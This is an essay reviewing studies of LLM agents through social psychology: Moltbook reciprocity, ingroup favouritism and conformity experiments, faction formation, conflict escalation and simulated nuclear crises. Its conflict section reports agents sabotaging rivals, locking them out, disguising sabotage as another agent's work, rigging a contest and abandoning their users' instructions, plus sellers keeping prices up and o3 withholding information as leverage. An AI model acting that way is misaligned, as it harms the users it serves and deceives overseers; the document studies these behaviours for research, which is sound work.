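The agents rarely responded to one another. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 1.3 million posts over 40 days and found reciprocity of 3.3%, compared with 22 to 60% on human platforms. More than nine in ten of the agents that started discussions never returned to them. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that when one agent commented on another's post, the second commented on one of the first's posts only about 1% of the time. Hou and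 Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, found fewer mutual ties than in random networks where each agent had as many links as it did on Moltbook, which suggests that a few hyperactive accounts don't explain the low reciprocity.

This is weaker evidence against theories that explain cooperation by reciprocity than it looks, because those theories predict cooperation only among players who expect to meet again, recognise each other and have something to gain. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe agents with no lasting memory between sessions and no goals of their own on the forum. People might not return many favours under those conditions either. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found the exchanges fast, shallow and full of repeated text, but leaves open the possibility that agents are social in ways that don't resemble human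 conversation.

The findings about influence seem to conflict. Li and colleagues found that agents hardly adapted to feedback, since upvotes affected what they wrote no more than random scores would have. *MoltNet* (2026) reports that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and that hostile posts early in a discussion led to more conflict in later replies. These findings could both be true, because an agent can post more often without changing its subject, and can match the tone of a discussion without carrying anything from it into later ones. *MoltNet* also found that agents rarely escalated a quarrel and tended to drop out instead.

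Some of the most human-looking behaviour on Moltbook may have come from humans. Owners could tell their agents what to post, and a security flaw let people post as any agent. The security company Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. Li and colleagues assume that no people took part, whereas Hou and Ji describe the platform as a hybrid of humans and AI.

Ning Li tried to measure human influence on agents' posts from their timing. An agent that follows its schedule should post at regular intervals, while prompts from its owner should make the intervals irregular. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 46 hours, for example, have an average of 10 hours and a standard deviation of 18 hours, which gives a score of 1.8. Li counted scores above 1 as a sign of human influence and scores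 below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy. Of 9,838 agents, 55% scored above 1, 15% scored below 0.5, and the rest were unclear.

Agents had also founded a joke religion and posted manifestos against humanity, which got a lot of press coverage. Li traced six such themes to their earliest posts, and none came from a clearly autonomous agent. Posts hostile to humans fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.06% after a 44-hour shutdown that required owners to reconnect their agents. The manifestos may therefore have been the work of people rather than evidence of group conflict between agents and people.

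Li's percentages are less certain than the general point. Irregular timing can have causes other than human influence, such as an unreliable computer. Li relies on the shutdown as the main check on the method, but reports in one place that human-influenced agents returned first and in another that autonomous agents did.

The best evidence about what causes agents' behaviour on Moltbook comes from changes to the site's instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six of these changes from archived copies. Strict limits, for example on how often agents could post, changed behaviour immediately. Agents ignored advice to upvote good posts until it became a step in the checklist. A step telling agents to answer replies to their own posts might therefore have raised reciprocity a lot without changing how the agents regarded one another.

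Researchers knew exactly what each agent had seen in the naming game, although the task was artificial. The activity on Moltbook was real, but it is often impossible to tell whether a post came from the agent, its owner or the checklist.

### Controls for a claim of transfer

Before concluding that a human theory holds for language-model agents, researchers should use at least four controls. If they also claim that a remedy for people works for agents, they need to test it on agents.

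- Scripted histories. Researchers should write the record of past encounters themselves and change one detail at a time, such as who caused an injury. They should also swap the labels, as in the game with Q and M, to check that the agent is responding to the events and not to the names.
- Costly choices. An agent that favours its group or punishes a cheat should have to give up something it is trying to get, and researchers should vary the price. One study of favouritism among agents combines this with scripted histories.
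- Disguised scenarios. The same payoffs should appear in several unfamiliar settings, including some that look like ordinary work. Researchers can ask separate copies of the model what they think each setting is testing, and compare the results for settings that the copies recognise and settings that they don't.
- Human comparison groups. People should do the same task with the same instructions. Otherwise, a difference between today's agents and Tajfel's schoolboys could come from the changes to the experiment.

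## Why language-model agents favour their own group

A language model told only the group names of two strangers will often give more points to the one in its own group, as Tajfel's schoolboys did. The cause is harder to establish. An agent might value its group, as social identity theory supposes people do, copy what it has seen its group do, or expect members of its group to favour it in return. In the preprint *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (October 2026), Chen tried to distinguish such causes by running about 4,400 small societies of agents.

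### A free choice and a costly one

In Chen's basic set-up, eight agents belong to two groups with arbitrary names, such as Circle and Square, and know one another by handles like A3. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between two others, one from its own group and one from the other group. Each agent keeps a log of the allocations that involved it, which has about thirty entries by the end. Chen then gives each agent a series of decisions, and the agent has no memory of its earlier decisions when it makes the next. Across these decisions, Chen varies whether the agent sees its log and whether it sees the group names.

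Favouritism here means the points an agent gives to the member of its own group minus the points it gives to the outsider, so a 7–3 split counts as 4. The label effect (Chen calls it the cue effect) is how much favouritism rises when an agent without a log sees the group names. The history effect is how much further favouritism rises when the agent also has its log.

Chen ran the decisions in two versions. In the first, the agent has to give away all ten points, and the prompt adds that "you receive nothing either way". In the second, the agent may keep as many points as it likes. Chen found no published minimal-group study of language models in which giving left the agent with less.

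This one change largely reversed the results. Twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 points in the free version, with a median of about 6. In the costly version, the median for these models fell to about 2. The history effect was typically about 1 point in the free version, but rose to between about 3.5 and 8 points on 11 of the 15 models once giving had a cost. Chen repeated the main tests on three Claude models. Here are the effects for five of the eighteen models, in points out of ten:

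| Model | Label effect, free | Label effect, costly | History effect, free | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, can't tell an insider from an outsider without a log or group names, so its favouritism should then be about zero. In the free version, the names alone raise it to about 9.57, nearly a 10–0 split, and the log adds the remaining 0.43. The history effect is tiny here because favouritism can't go above 10, not because Terra ignores history. In the costly version, the names raise favouritism to about 2.25 and the log adds 7.75, which again makes 10, so Terra with a log keeps nothing and gives everything to its own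 side.

These figures exaggerate the change in how partial the agents are, because agents with a log also give more away. Most models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points without a log, but at most 2.8 with one. Suppose an agent keeps 6 points and gives 3 to an insider and 1 to an outsider, so its favouritism is 2. If it later gives away all ten in the same proportion, 7.5 to 2.5, its favouritism rises to 5, although it is no more partial.

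The agents' sacrifice was also only nominal, since they couldn't spend the points. The version without a sacrifice closely resembles Tajfel's experiment, whereas the version with one is more like a dictator game, in which one player divides money with another who has no say. Models may have responded partly to these resemblances. When Chen deleted the sentence about receiving nothing, which left the payoffs unchanged, the share of all-or-nothing splits dropped from over half to a quarter.

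The prompt's wording also affected the results in the costly version. When Chen rewrote the prompt as plain prose, GPT-4.1 mini's history effect fell from 3.77 to −0.10. In the nine stronger models, the effect stayed above 2 points in all four wordings, and Chen makes the strong claim about history only for those models. The samples were small, with four to eight societies per condition.

### What the agents had seen

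To find out which aspect of the history mattered, Chen replaced the real logs with scripted ones. When each group favoured itself in the script, Terra favoured its own group by 8.96 points. When everyone shared equally, Terra's favouritism fell to 0.24 points. When Terra's own group had favoured the other side, Terra's favouritism was −9.01 points, meaning it gave nearly everything to the outsider. The other OpenAI models followed the same pattern. Their favouritism was between 0 and 1.6 points after equal sharing, and all of them favoured the outsider after the reversed history, though the smallest model did so by less than a point.

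Generosity alone can't explain this reversal. Data leakage, the objection Barrie and Törnberg raised about conventions, doesn't easily explain it either, because a model reproducing Tajfel's result from its training data would favour its own group whatever the log contained.

In another script, each group favoured its own members, but one insider had been stingy to the agent and one outsider had been generous. The eleven stronger models gave more to the generous outsider than to the stingy insider. The four smallest still gave more to the insider, perhaps because they were worse at keeping track of individuals.

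Chen also found that agents can appear to have a lasting group bias because they recognise individuals whose groups they remember. Other researchers had inferred such a bias when agents still favoured their own side after a history of play, even with the group names hidden. When Chen hid the names and also gave the two candidates new handles, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. New handles made little difference when the group names were visible, and agents also favoured strangers who carried their own group's name.

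Chen concludes that agents conform to the behaviour they have observed. They use the label to decide which strangers that behaviour applies to, but an individual's record can override the label. On this view, agents favour their group without identifying with it.

The most striking case is GPT-6 Astra, which split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies in live games but favoured its own group by about 5 points when a scripted log showed other agents favouring theirs. A log that showed only its own past favouritism had almost no effect. Because Astra shares equally at the start, agents in an all-Astra society only ever see equal sharing.

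Conformity can't explain favouritism in the first round, when agents have nothing to copy, so something else must cause it. The group label has only a small effect when giving has a cost, but if every agent favours its own group slightly in the first round, every agent has favouritism to copy in the second. Many of Chen's later experiments also began with the free version, in which the label has its largest effect. The label can therefore start the process even if it only weakly influences any single decision.

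Claude Opus 5.5 fits this account less neatly. It copied its group's generosity to outsiders, favouring them by 3.23 points, but hardly copied its group's favouritism (0.83). An agent that only conformed would have copied both. Chen suggests that a model can have a built-in reluctance to favour its own side, in which case its behaviour doesn't depend only on what it has seen.

### Betrayal, shame and a better offer

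If agents favour their group because of what they have seen it do, a change in the group's conduct should change how they treat it. In one test, two named members of an agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the others went along with it. Chen asked agents to rate how strongly they identified with each group. On every model, the targeted agents switched from identifying more with their own group to identifying more with the other. However, most kept 8 or 9 of their ten points for themselves rather than favouring the other group.

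Chen compared four ways of responding to the betrayal. Terra's favouritism fifteen rounds later was 2.3 when nobody did anything, 6.1 when the offenders apologised, 6.9 when they returned the points and 9.3 when the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. Chen takes the reprimand's success as evidence for conformity, since a reprimand shows what the group approves of. But a reprimand also shows the victim that it still belongs, so social identity theory could predict the same result.

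Agents' stated pride in their group also depended on what other members did. It fell on all fifteen OpenAI models when a member was caught cheating, but rose on only eight when a member succeeded. The drop was still there three rounds after the events had ended, while the increase had faded on every model except Astra. Chen counts this as a match with human behaviour.

Two other human patterns did not appear. People tend to judge a misbehaving member of their own group more harshly than an outsider who does the same thing, which psychologists call the black sheep effect. Several models, mostly smaller or older ones, were instead between 1 and 4.3 points more lenient towards their own cheat. Social identity theory also predicts that people will leave a low-status group for a better one if they can move freely. Chen made agents 2,304 offers to change group at no charge and keep their wealth.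 Agents on eight of the fifteen models accepted none of these offers, and agents on six others accepted at most 10%. Poor agents turned down richer groups, often because their own group had returned their support. An invitation from the richest other group persuaded far more agents on some of the weaker models, including 93% of those on GPT-4o, but almost none on several stronger models.

Some of these findings rely on what agents reported, which could be misleading. When another group persecuted theirs, agents running on GPT-4.1 and Astra never said they would leave. But when Chen let them leave by giving up 3 of their 10 points, all of them did. People's answers also differ from their actions, but here the difference is a reason to rely more on how agents used their points than on their ratings of pride and identification.

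### Labels in groups with a shared task

Chen's agents had to divide points between two groups, so the task made the groups relevant. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested what happens when agents succeed or fail together and their groups have nothing to do with the task. They had 9 to 25 agents play together, drawn from up to five model families, such as Gemma and Qwen. In one game, the agents had to elect a leader with at least three quarters of the votes. In the other, they had to vote one another out until only a few remained. Each agent voted every round and sent a message to two others.

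In some runs, the prompt told agents which family they and the others belonged to. To measure whether the agents split into factions, Del Giudice and colleagues recorded how often an agent's next vote matched that of a peer who had contacted it. They then looked for clusters of agents that followed one another and scored how closely these matched the families, where about 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The scores were between 0.02 and 0.08 when agents weren't told the families, but rose to between 0.24 and 0.53 in the election and between 0.55 and 0.76 in the exclusion game when they were.

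To test whether the agents recognised relatives by writing style rather than by label, Del Giudice and colleagues gave every agent a false family name, so that a Qwen agent might believe it was a Gemma agent. The factions mostly followed the false names rather than the true families. Arbitrary colours also produced factions, so the reputations of the model families can't be the whole explanation. These results make it less likely that two companies' agents would bond over a shared underlying model unless somebody told them about it.

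The factions hurt the groups' performance. Across the cooperative games, groups with labels took 30% more rounds on average and generated 55% more text than groups without labels, and they succeeded 81% of the time instead of 96%. Del Giudice and colleagues also had groups elect a leader whose answer to a difficult science question would count as the whole group's. Groups of nine succeeded 82% of the time without labels and 75% with them.

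The factions may have formed to coordinate votes rather than out of loyalty. The agents in the exclusion game had to agree on whom to vote out, and "vote out the Qwen agents" is a simple plan that everyone can understand. The family label would then be one of Schelling's focal points, though a poor one, since each family can just as easily propose a different victim. Either loyalty or competing plans would explain why the groups wasted so many rounds.

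These results can be reconciled with Chen's finding that a label alone has little effect when agents lose something by giving. In these games, an agent lost nothing by siding with its own label, as in the version of Chen's experiment where giving took nothing from the giver, and it had many rounds in which to copy others. If Chen is right, the factions should be weak in the early rounds and grow as agents see others vote along family lines. Researchers could check this from the round-by-round votes.

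### Conformity as a product of identity

Chen contrasts conformity with identity, but many social psychologists regard conformity as one effect of identity. In their view, people who see themselves as members of a group start to think of its typical behaviour as their own. A supporter who sings because the crowd is singing is conforming, but probably wouldn't join in with the away fans. To find out whether agents conform without identity, researchers therefore must test whether agents copy their own group more readily than another.

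In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave twelve openly available models questions with one correct answer, together with the answers of seven peers who all agreed on the same wrong one. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when nobody had a group, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6% when they belonged to another group. When the groups were meaningless colours, the rate for peers from another group fell to 4.2%. The models hadn't seen either group do anything before, so the label alone must have changed how much influence the peers had.

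This counts against the idea that agents simply copy whatever they observe. The effect is smaller than in people, though. In the human experiment that Soffer and colleagues followed, conformity was 32% without groups, 58% with a majority from the participant's own group and 8% with a majority of outsiders. The difference also mostly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before they answered. They then followed their own group 8.1% of the time and outsiders 5.6%, compared with 6.7% without groups, and only the colour groups still had a statistically clear effect. This fits a quick association between "us" and "right" better than a group identity, which a little reasoning probably wouldn't remove.

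The models also responded differently from people to an ally who gave the right answer. In Solomon Asch's experiments, one such ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. But when the majority came from a model's own group and the ally was an outsider, the model became more likely to follow the majority (21.4%). Agents therefore favour their own group, as people do, but an ally may not help them resist it.

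Another of Chen's results makes identity look less important. After agents had changed groups, Chen asked them to divide points between two strangers, one with the old group's name and one with the new. Agents running on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured the stranger with the new group's name. Some said they still preferred the old group while giving their points to the new one. If agents have an attachment that affects these choices, it moves to a new group very easily.

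### Expected favours

Psychologists also disagree about whether identity explains favouritism in people. Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015), in *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, distinguish two main explanations. The social identity account attributes favouritism mostly to preferences. People care more about how members of their own group fare. The other account, which the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues call bounded generalized reciprocity, attributes it mostly to beliefs. People expect favours to be returned within their group, though not necessarily by the person they helped, and they don't expect the same from outsiders.

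In Tajfel's experiment, each boy would receive whatever the others gave him, so a boy who expected his group to favour its own members had a reason to do the same, even if he didn't care about the group. Everett and colleagues cite an experiment by Karp and colleagues in which the favouritism vanished when what participants earned no longer depended on the others.

*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined the results of many experiments in which people could pay to benefit others. People cooperated more with their own group, by 0.32 standard deviations. The difference was 0.19 in dictator games, where the other player can't give anything back, and 0.42 in social dilemmas, where each player's outcome depends on what the other does. The bias was also stronger when both players knew each other's group than when only one did. Yamagishi would predict this,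 since a stranger who doesn't know that you are in the same group has no reason to treat you as a member.

The smaller figure isn't zero, however, so expected favours probably don't explain all of the favouritism. Everett and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people could take physical pain to spare someone else. Activity in a brain area associated with empathy best predicted whether they would do this for a member of their own group, which suggests concern for that person more than expectation of a return. The human evidence seems to support a mixture of the two motives, with beliefs about favours explaining much of the favouritism when people depend on one another.

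People's favouritism, like that of Chen's agents, also depends on experience. In *The development of ingroup favoritism in repeated social dilemmas*, participants played a prisoner's dilemma with ten people from their own university and ten from another, and their favouritism developed over the rounds. Romano, Balliet and colleagues (2017) found in *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* that people concerned about their reputation cooperated more with outsiders as well as insiders.

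Yamagishi's account fits much of what Chen found. It predicts that agents will favour strangers who carry their group's name, because any member might return a favour. It explains why agents side with a generous outsider over a stingy insider, and why so many gave past support as their reason for staying. It even fits the reversed history, since an agent can expect little from its own group if that group gives its points to outsiders. We therefore can't tell from Chen's scripts whether agents are copying or expecting favours. If they expect favours and Yamagishi is right about people, agents and people are more alike than social identity theory suggests.

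The label effect in the free version is harder to explain this way. Karp's participants stopped favouring their group when they had nothing to gain from the others, but Chen's agents made more all-or-nothing splits when the prompt included a reminder that they would receive nothing. The reminder was about the current decision, so an agent might still have expected favours later. This favouritism looks more like imitation of how group members behave in human text. If so, the initial favouritism and the favouritism that later develops from it may have different causes.

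Models also seem to vary more than people do. According to *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, people favoured their own group in every country studied, though by widely varying amounts. In Chen's live games, Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost no favouritism. Any explanation of why agents favour their own group has to allow for models that show little or no favouritism.

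### An experiment to separate the explanations

Chen's method could probably distinguish between the three explanations with a different script. Suppose every member of the agent's group has given 2 points to insiders and 8 to outsiders, while the outsiders have also given 2 points to the agent's group and 8 to one another. The agent then chooses whether to give points to an insider, give them to an outsider or keep them. If it copies its group, it should give more to the outsider. If it gives in order to receive, it should keep most of its points, because neither group has been generous to it. If it values its group, it should still give more to the insider.

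Because both groups favoured the same side, an agent that favours the outsider might be copying everyone or only its own group. In a second script, the agent's group could share equally while the other group favours itself. An agent that copies only its own group should then share equally, but one that copies everyone should show some favouritism. Researchers could then give the agent the other group's name and leave the log unchanged. If the agent now copies that group, the label determines whom it copies, and "conformity without identity" would be too simple an explanation.

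Researchers could test the role of expected favours more directly by telling the agent that nobody will be able to give it points after this decision, or that the recipients don't know which group it belongs to. Either change should reduce favouritism if it depends on expected favours, but should make little difference if the agent is copying its group or cares about it. Researchers should also include human participants, since Chen's study had none.

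The cause of the favouritism affects what a designer should do about it. If agents copy one another, a few rounds of equal sharing at the start might prevent favouritism altogether, as they seem to among Astra agents. If agents expect favours only from their own side, the designer could show them that outsiders return favours too. If they value the group, giving everyone a common group name might help, as it often does among people. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the labels from the agents and showing them only to the software that manages the group. This could help under any of the three explanations, but it works only where agents don't need to know whom they are dealing with, and an agent that buys and sells for a company usually needs to know.

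## How conflicts between agents escalate and end

An agent can give its own side a few extra points without fighting anyone. Among people, fights usually develop in steps. One person gets in another's way, the other suspects malice and retaliates, and the exchange gets worse until one side wins, gives up or offers terms. The closest study so far of whether agents follow these steps is Anthropic's experiment with three copies of one model, published in August 2026.

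### Three agents and one program

Anthropic based the experiment on behavior it had seen from agents in real use. Its researchers gave three copies of a model their own virtual machines and told each to convert the same Python program, stored on a fourth machine, into a different language (for example, Rust, Go and TypeScript). The program could end up in only one language, so at most one agent could succeed. None of the agents knew about the others at the start. The researchers did 120 runs per model, each lasting up to four hours.

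Whichever model they ran on, the agents soon decided that someone was deliberately interfering with them. They protected their own work and sabotaged everyone else's. They locked one another out of the machine, left software running that kept undoing a rival's work, and disguised some of the sabotage, occasionally as the work of another agent. Their methods became more aggressive during the runs.

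A run ended by force if one agent took away the others' access, by passivity if all but one refused to go on fighting, or by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The remaining runs were still unsettled after four hours. Most runs with the two earliest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or remained unsettled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because in some runs with Mythos 5 and the related Mythos Preview, one agent locked out its rivals before restoring their access and negotiating. Someone who saw only the final state would count such a run as a success, even though some users' agents had been locked out for part of it. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and can use force sooner.

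### Suspicion and retaliation

Each agent correctly concluded that somebody was replacing its work on purpose, but at least at first it misjudged the reason. The others only wanted the program in a different language. This mistake resembles the hostile attribution that Kenneth Dodge found in aggressive schoolboys.

Dodge could call the aggressive boys' assumption of hostility a bias because he also tested less aggressive boys and situations where the intention was clear. Anthropic reports no runs in which the obstruction had an obviously innocent cause, and no comparison with human engineers in the same position. An engineer whose work vanished three times in an hour might also suspect a colleague, though a calmer one might ask whether their managers had given them contradictory orders, since that is presumably more common than sabotage in a software company.

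The suspicion also became true, because once one agent had attacked another, the victim was right to think that another agent wanted to stop it. Morton Deutsch's crude law, that the effects of competition lead to more competition, describes this well, and it holds whether or not anyone involved has feelings.

The next steps only partly match Pruitt and Rubin's account of escalation. The agents' tactics got heavier, and a dispute about a program turned into one about who could use the machine at all. But in Pruitt and Rubin's account, each side's aim also shifts from doing well to winning, and then to hurting the opponent. The agents clearly tried to win, but Anthropic doesn't report any that kept attacking after the attacks stopped helping with the job.

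Pruitt and Rubin also thought that a long conflict can change people's attitudes so much that the fight outlasts its original cause. In these runs, many agents instead apologized after a period of sabotage, removed what they had planted, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in. One agent running on Opus 4.8 wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly". Most runs with the newer models settled within two hours, which may have been too short for attitudes to harden, although the agents carried out a lot of sabotage in that time.

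In the virtual town that Abdurahman and colleagues built, agents that used hateful language in one hour were no more likely to use it in the next, and such language didn't predict later hostile acts. Hostile acts made further ones only slightly more likely. Favouritism towards the agent's own group was more persistent, and it did predict hostile acts. If this holds elsewhere, people who monitor agents for signs of trouble may learn more from how the agents divide things than from whether they use hateful language.

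### Making peace without a shared goal

At Robbers Cave, the staff had to arrange shared goals before the two groups would make peace. Nobody arranged any for Anthropic's agents. They did have one interest in common, because a program that three agents keep replacing is no use to any of their users. An agent running on Mythos Preview noticed this, but it used the point as an argument for locking the others out, since the alternative might be "an infinite deploy war that makes prod unusable". ("Prod" is the live version of the program.)

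This wasn't a shared goal in Sherif's sense, because one agent could reach it alone. If one agent can protect the common interest by force, that interest gives it no reason to make peace and may even make force look responsible.

The truces may also fall short of reconciliation. At Robbers Cave, the goodwill from the first shared task had faded by the end of the day. Anthropic followed its agents for four hours and doesn't report giving them a second job, so nobody knows whether their good relations would have lasted through one.

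In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents devised their own way to settle the conflict. They agreed to test which language produced the best-performing program and to let the winner keep the codebase. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to "be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents conceded gracefully, abandoning their users' instructions.

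This has no close parallel among people. When people settle a dispute by contest, those who own the prize have usually agreed to it. If three families each hired a builder for the same plot, the builders would normally phone their clients before racing to decide who stays. Peace between agents also isn't necessarily good for the people they work for, or for anyone else. In the same study, sellers avoided conflict by agreeing to keep prices up.

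The contest served the same purpose as Powell's lottery for prizes that can't be divided. The losing agents kept the deal, though they could still have fought and had shown plenty of skill at sabotage. Perhaps each expected the winner to defend itself if the fight resumed. Or perhaps they had learned from human text to accept the result of a fair contest, even one in which a competitor had carefully chosen the measures.

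### Whether the instructions are enough

A simpler explanation is that the agents took their instructions too literally. A person who asks for new shoes also wants them to fit and to leave enough money for rent, but an agent that takes the request literally may ignore all that. Anthropic suggests that agents sometimes pursue their instructions in this narrow way, at the expense of what the user would want overall. If three such agents have instructions that can't all be carried out, they will obstruct one another without any suspicion or resentment, just as a heater and an air conditioner set to different temperatures can run against each other.

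Several observations support this explanation. Fighting broke out with every model, the agents had no groups to be loyal to, and the conflict began before any of them knew the others existed. The sabotage also helped the agents do their assigned job. Even the disguises don't require human-like malice, because an agent that has seen a rival remove its software has a practical reason to hide the next version.

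But the instructions can't explain why the models differed. Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos 5 had the same kind of contradictory task, yet one mostly fought on while the other almost always made peace. Anthropic attributes the difference partly to whether a model considers what the others are trying to do and how they will react. Truces came when agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't simply hostile. An agent that cared only about getting the program into its own language also had no reason to honour a contest it had lost. The apologies are harder to interpret, because an apology may express regret but is also a good way to get a rival to stop.

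The instructions therefore seem enough to start the conflict, while beliefs about the other agents affect how it ends. Researchers could test the first claim by replacing the two rivals with a simple backup program that restores the Python version every few minutes. If the agent sabotages the program in the same way, social psychology isn't needed to explain the opening stages. Researchers could test the second claim by showing each agent the others' instructions at the start. If the agents are just following their instructions literally, the sabotage should continue, since the three jobs would still be incompatible. If mistaken suspicion caused much of the sabotage, most of it should disappear.

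### Simulated wars

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, is an early study of language models put in charge of simulated countries. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played national leaders, and another model worked out the consequences of their decisions. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five showed some escalation, which was sometimes sudden and hard to predict. Peaceful actions were still more common, and violent or nuclear ones were rare.

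That experiment had no human players, but *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised an American president on a clash between an aircraft carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models played the same game separately. The newer models resembled the experts less. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9.

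The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use a new AI weapon to choose targets. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, but Lamparth and colleagues concluded only that they can be more aggressive. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalating the crisis. It may have given more weight to the first priority, which was to protect American lives.

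Disagreements within the human teams were also more convincing than those in the simulated teams. A single model wrote the lines for every member of a simulated team, and Lamparth and colleagues describe the resulting discussions as a "farcical harmony". Having the model portray pacifists rather than aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Theories of escalation give a large role to individuals who urge their side on or hold it back, but the simulated teams had no such individuals.

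Those models are long out of date. Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 crises. On each turn, both leaders assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match it. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

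Over 329 turns, no leader chose any of the eight actions that made a concession, however small. The most accommodating action any leader chose was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices. Leaders used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. When one leader took a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. This pattern looks much like Pruitt and Rubin's spiral of retaliation.

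The rules discouraged concessions, though. On each turn, the side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the difference in aggression, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. In the bargaining model, peace is attractive because fighting destroys part of what the parties are fighting over. In this game, combat wore down both sides' forces, but victory depended mainly on territory, so a leader who made a concession moved closer to defeat and got little in return. Human players might also have refused to concede, but Payne did not test any.

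GPT-5.2's behaviour is harder to explain by the rules of the game. In games without a deadline, it usually said it would show restraint and did so, and it lost every time to the other models. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Payne suspects that training had made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that the certainty of defeat could overcome this reluctance. The incentive view explains the change more simply, because a leader who is about to lose anyway risks little by escalating on the final turn, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 was so restrained before. The deadlines also belonged to particular scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may have contributed to the change.

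Goldstein expected differences between the players to matter less than the structure of the game. In a scenario about an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to a strategic nuclear threat in a 16-turn game. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Two single games are weak evidence, but they count against Goldstein's expectation for models of this kind.

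Payne also included accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15% chance of coming out more aggressive than the leader had intended, and only that leader knew it was a mistake. This is a good test of hostile attribution, because the opponent sees a harmful act and has to guess the intention. Payne reports that opponents couldn't tell accidents from deliberate escalation, but the examples he quotes are of leaders considering how to exploit their own accidents. Assuming the worst was also often reasonable, because Claude deliberately went further than it had announced in 60 to 70% of its more serious actions. GPT-5.2 attributed some of this to Claude's poor understanding of itself, which is nearly the opposite of hostile attribution.

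Models may use nuclear weapons so readily in simulations because they lack fear, which Payne thinks restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis. Campos and colleagues held that two parties can't be in conflict without emotion. If fear restrained leaders in 1962, then emotion also keeps conflicts from getting worse, and agents without it may fight more readily. But Payne also points out that people have only about eighty years of experience with nuclear weapons, and their restraint might be more fragile than it looks. The models' strikes were also simulated, and people might choose nuclear strikes too in a game where no one dies.

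### Whether human remedies work on agents

People who want to end a conflict often start by bringing the two sides together. *GroupEnvoy* (2026), which describes a chatbot that speaks for one group to members of another, lists four conditions under which contact reduces prejudice among people: equal status, common goals, cooperation and institutional support. Anthropic's agents had equal status but opposing goals, and many still made peace after communicating.

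On their own, the results from the virtual town of Abdurahman and colleagues could support either more contact between groups or none. Hostility tended to fall after peaceful contact, and a lower level of threat doesn't explain this, because threats didn't make such contact any rarer. But keeping the groups apart also went with fewer hostile acts, although when one group was four times as large as the other, the hostility came mainly from the larger group.

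*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested shared goals more directly. Ten copies of a model each held different information that the others needed to finish their tasks. Agents lost nothing by sharing it, and their instructions were to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. Yet groups running on OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many tasks as perfect cooperators would have. They reached 95% when software answered every request automatically, so they were capable of the work. o3's private reasoning often described information as a bargaining chip or mentioned keeping leverage, though the agents had nothing to gain by withholding it.

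The evidence that agents were unwilling to help is less convincing for o3-mini, an older and weaker model. Its agents answered 95% of the requests they received in the ordinary game, and the groups reached 50% of the maximum. When software made all the requests for them, the groups reached only 17%. Yadav and colleagues interpret this as a failure to cooperate, but the agents may have had too many requests to handle.

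A small payment for sharing, worth a tenth of a task, raised o3's groups from 17% to about 49% of the maximum. Sherif's boys cooperated without payment because each of them was thirsty. The agents' instructions gave them a shared goal, but their own earnings didn't depend on it, and o3 seems to have acted more on the earnings. Writing "you are all on the same team" into a prompt may therefore not give agents a shared goal in Sherif's sense.

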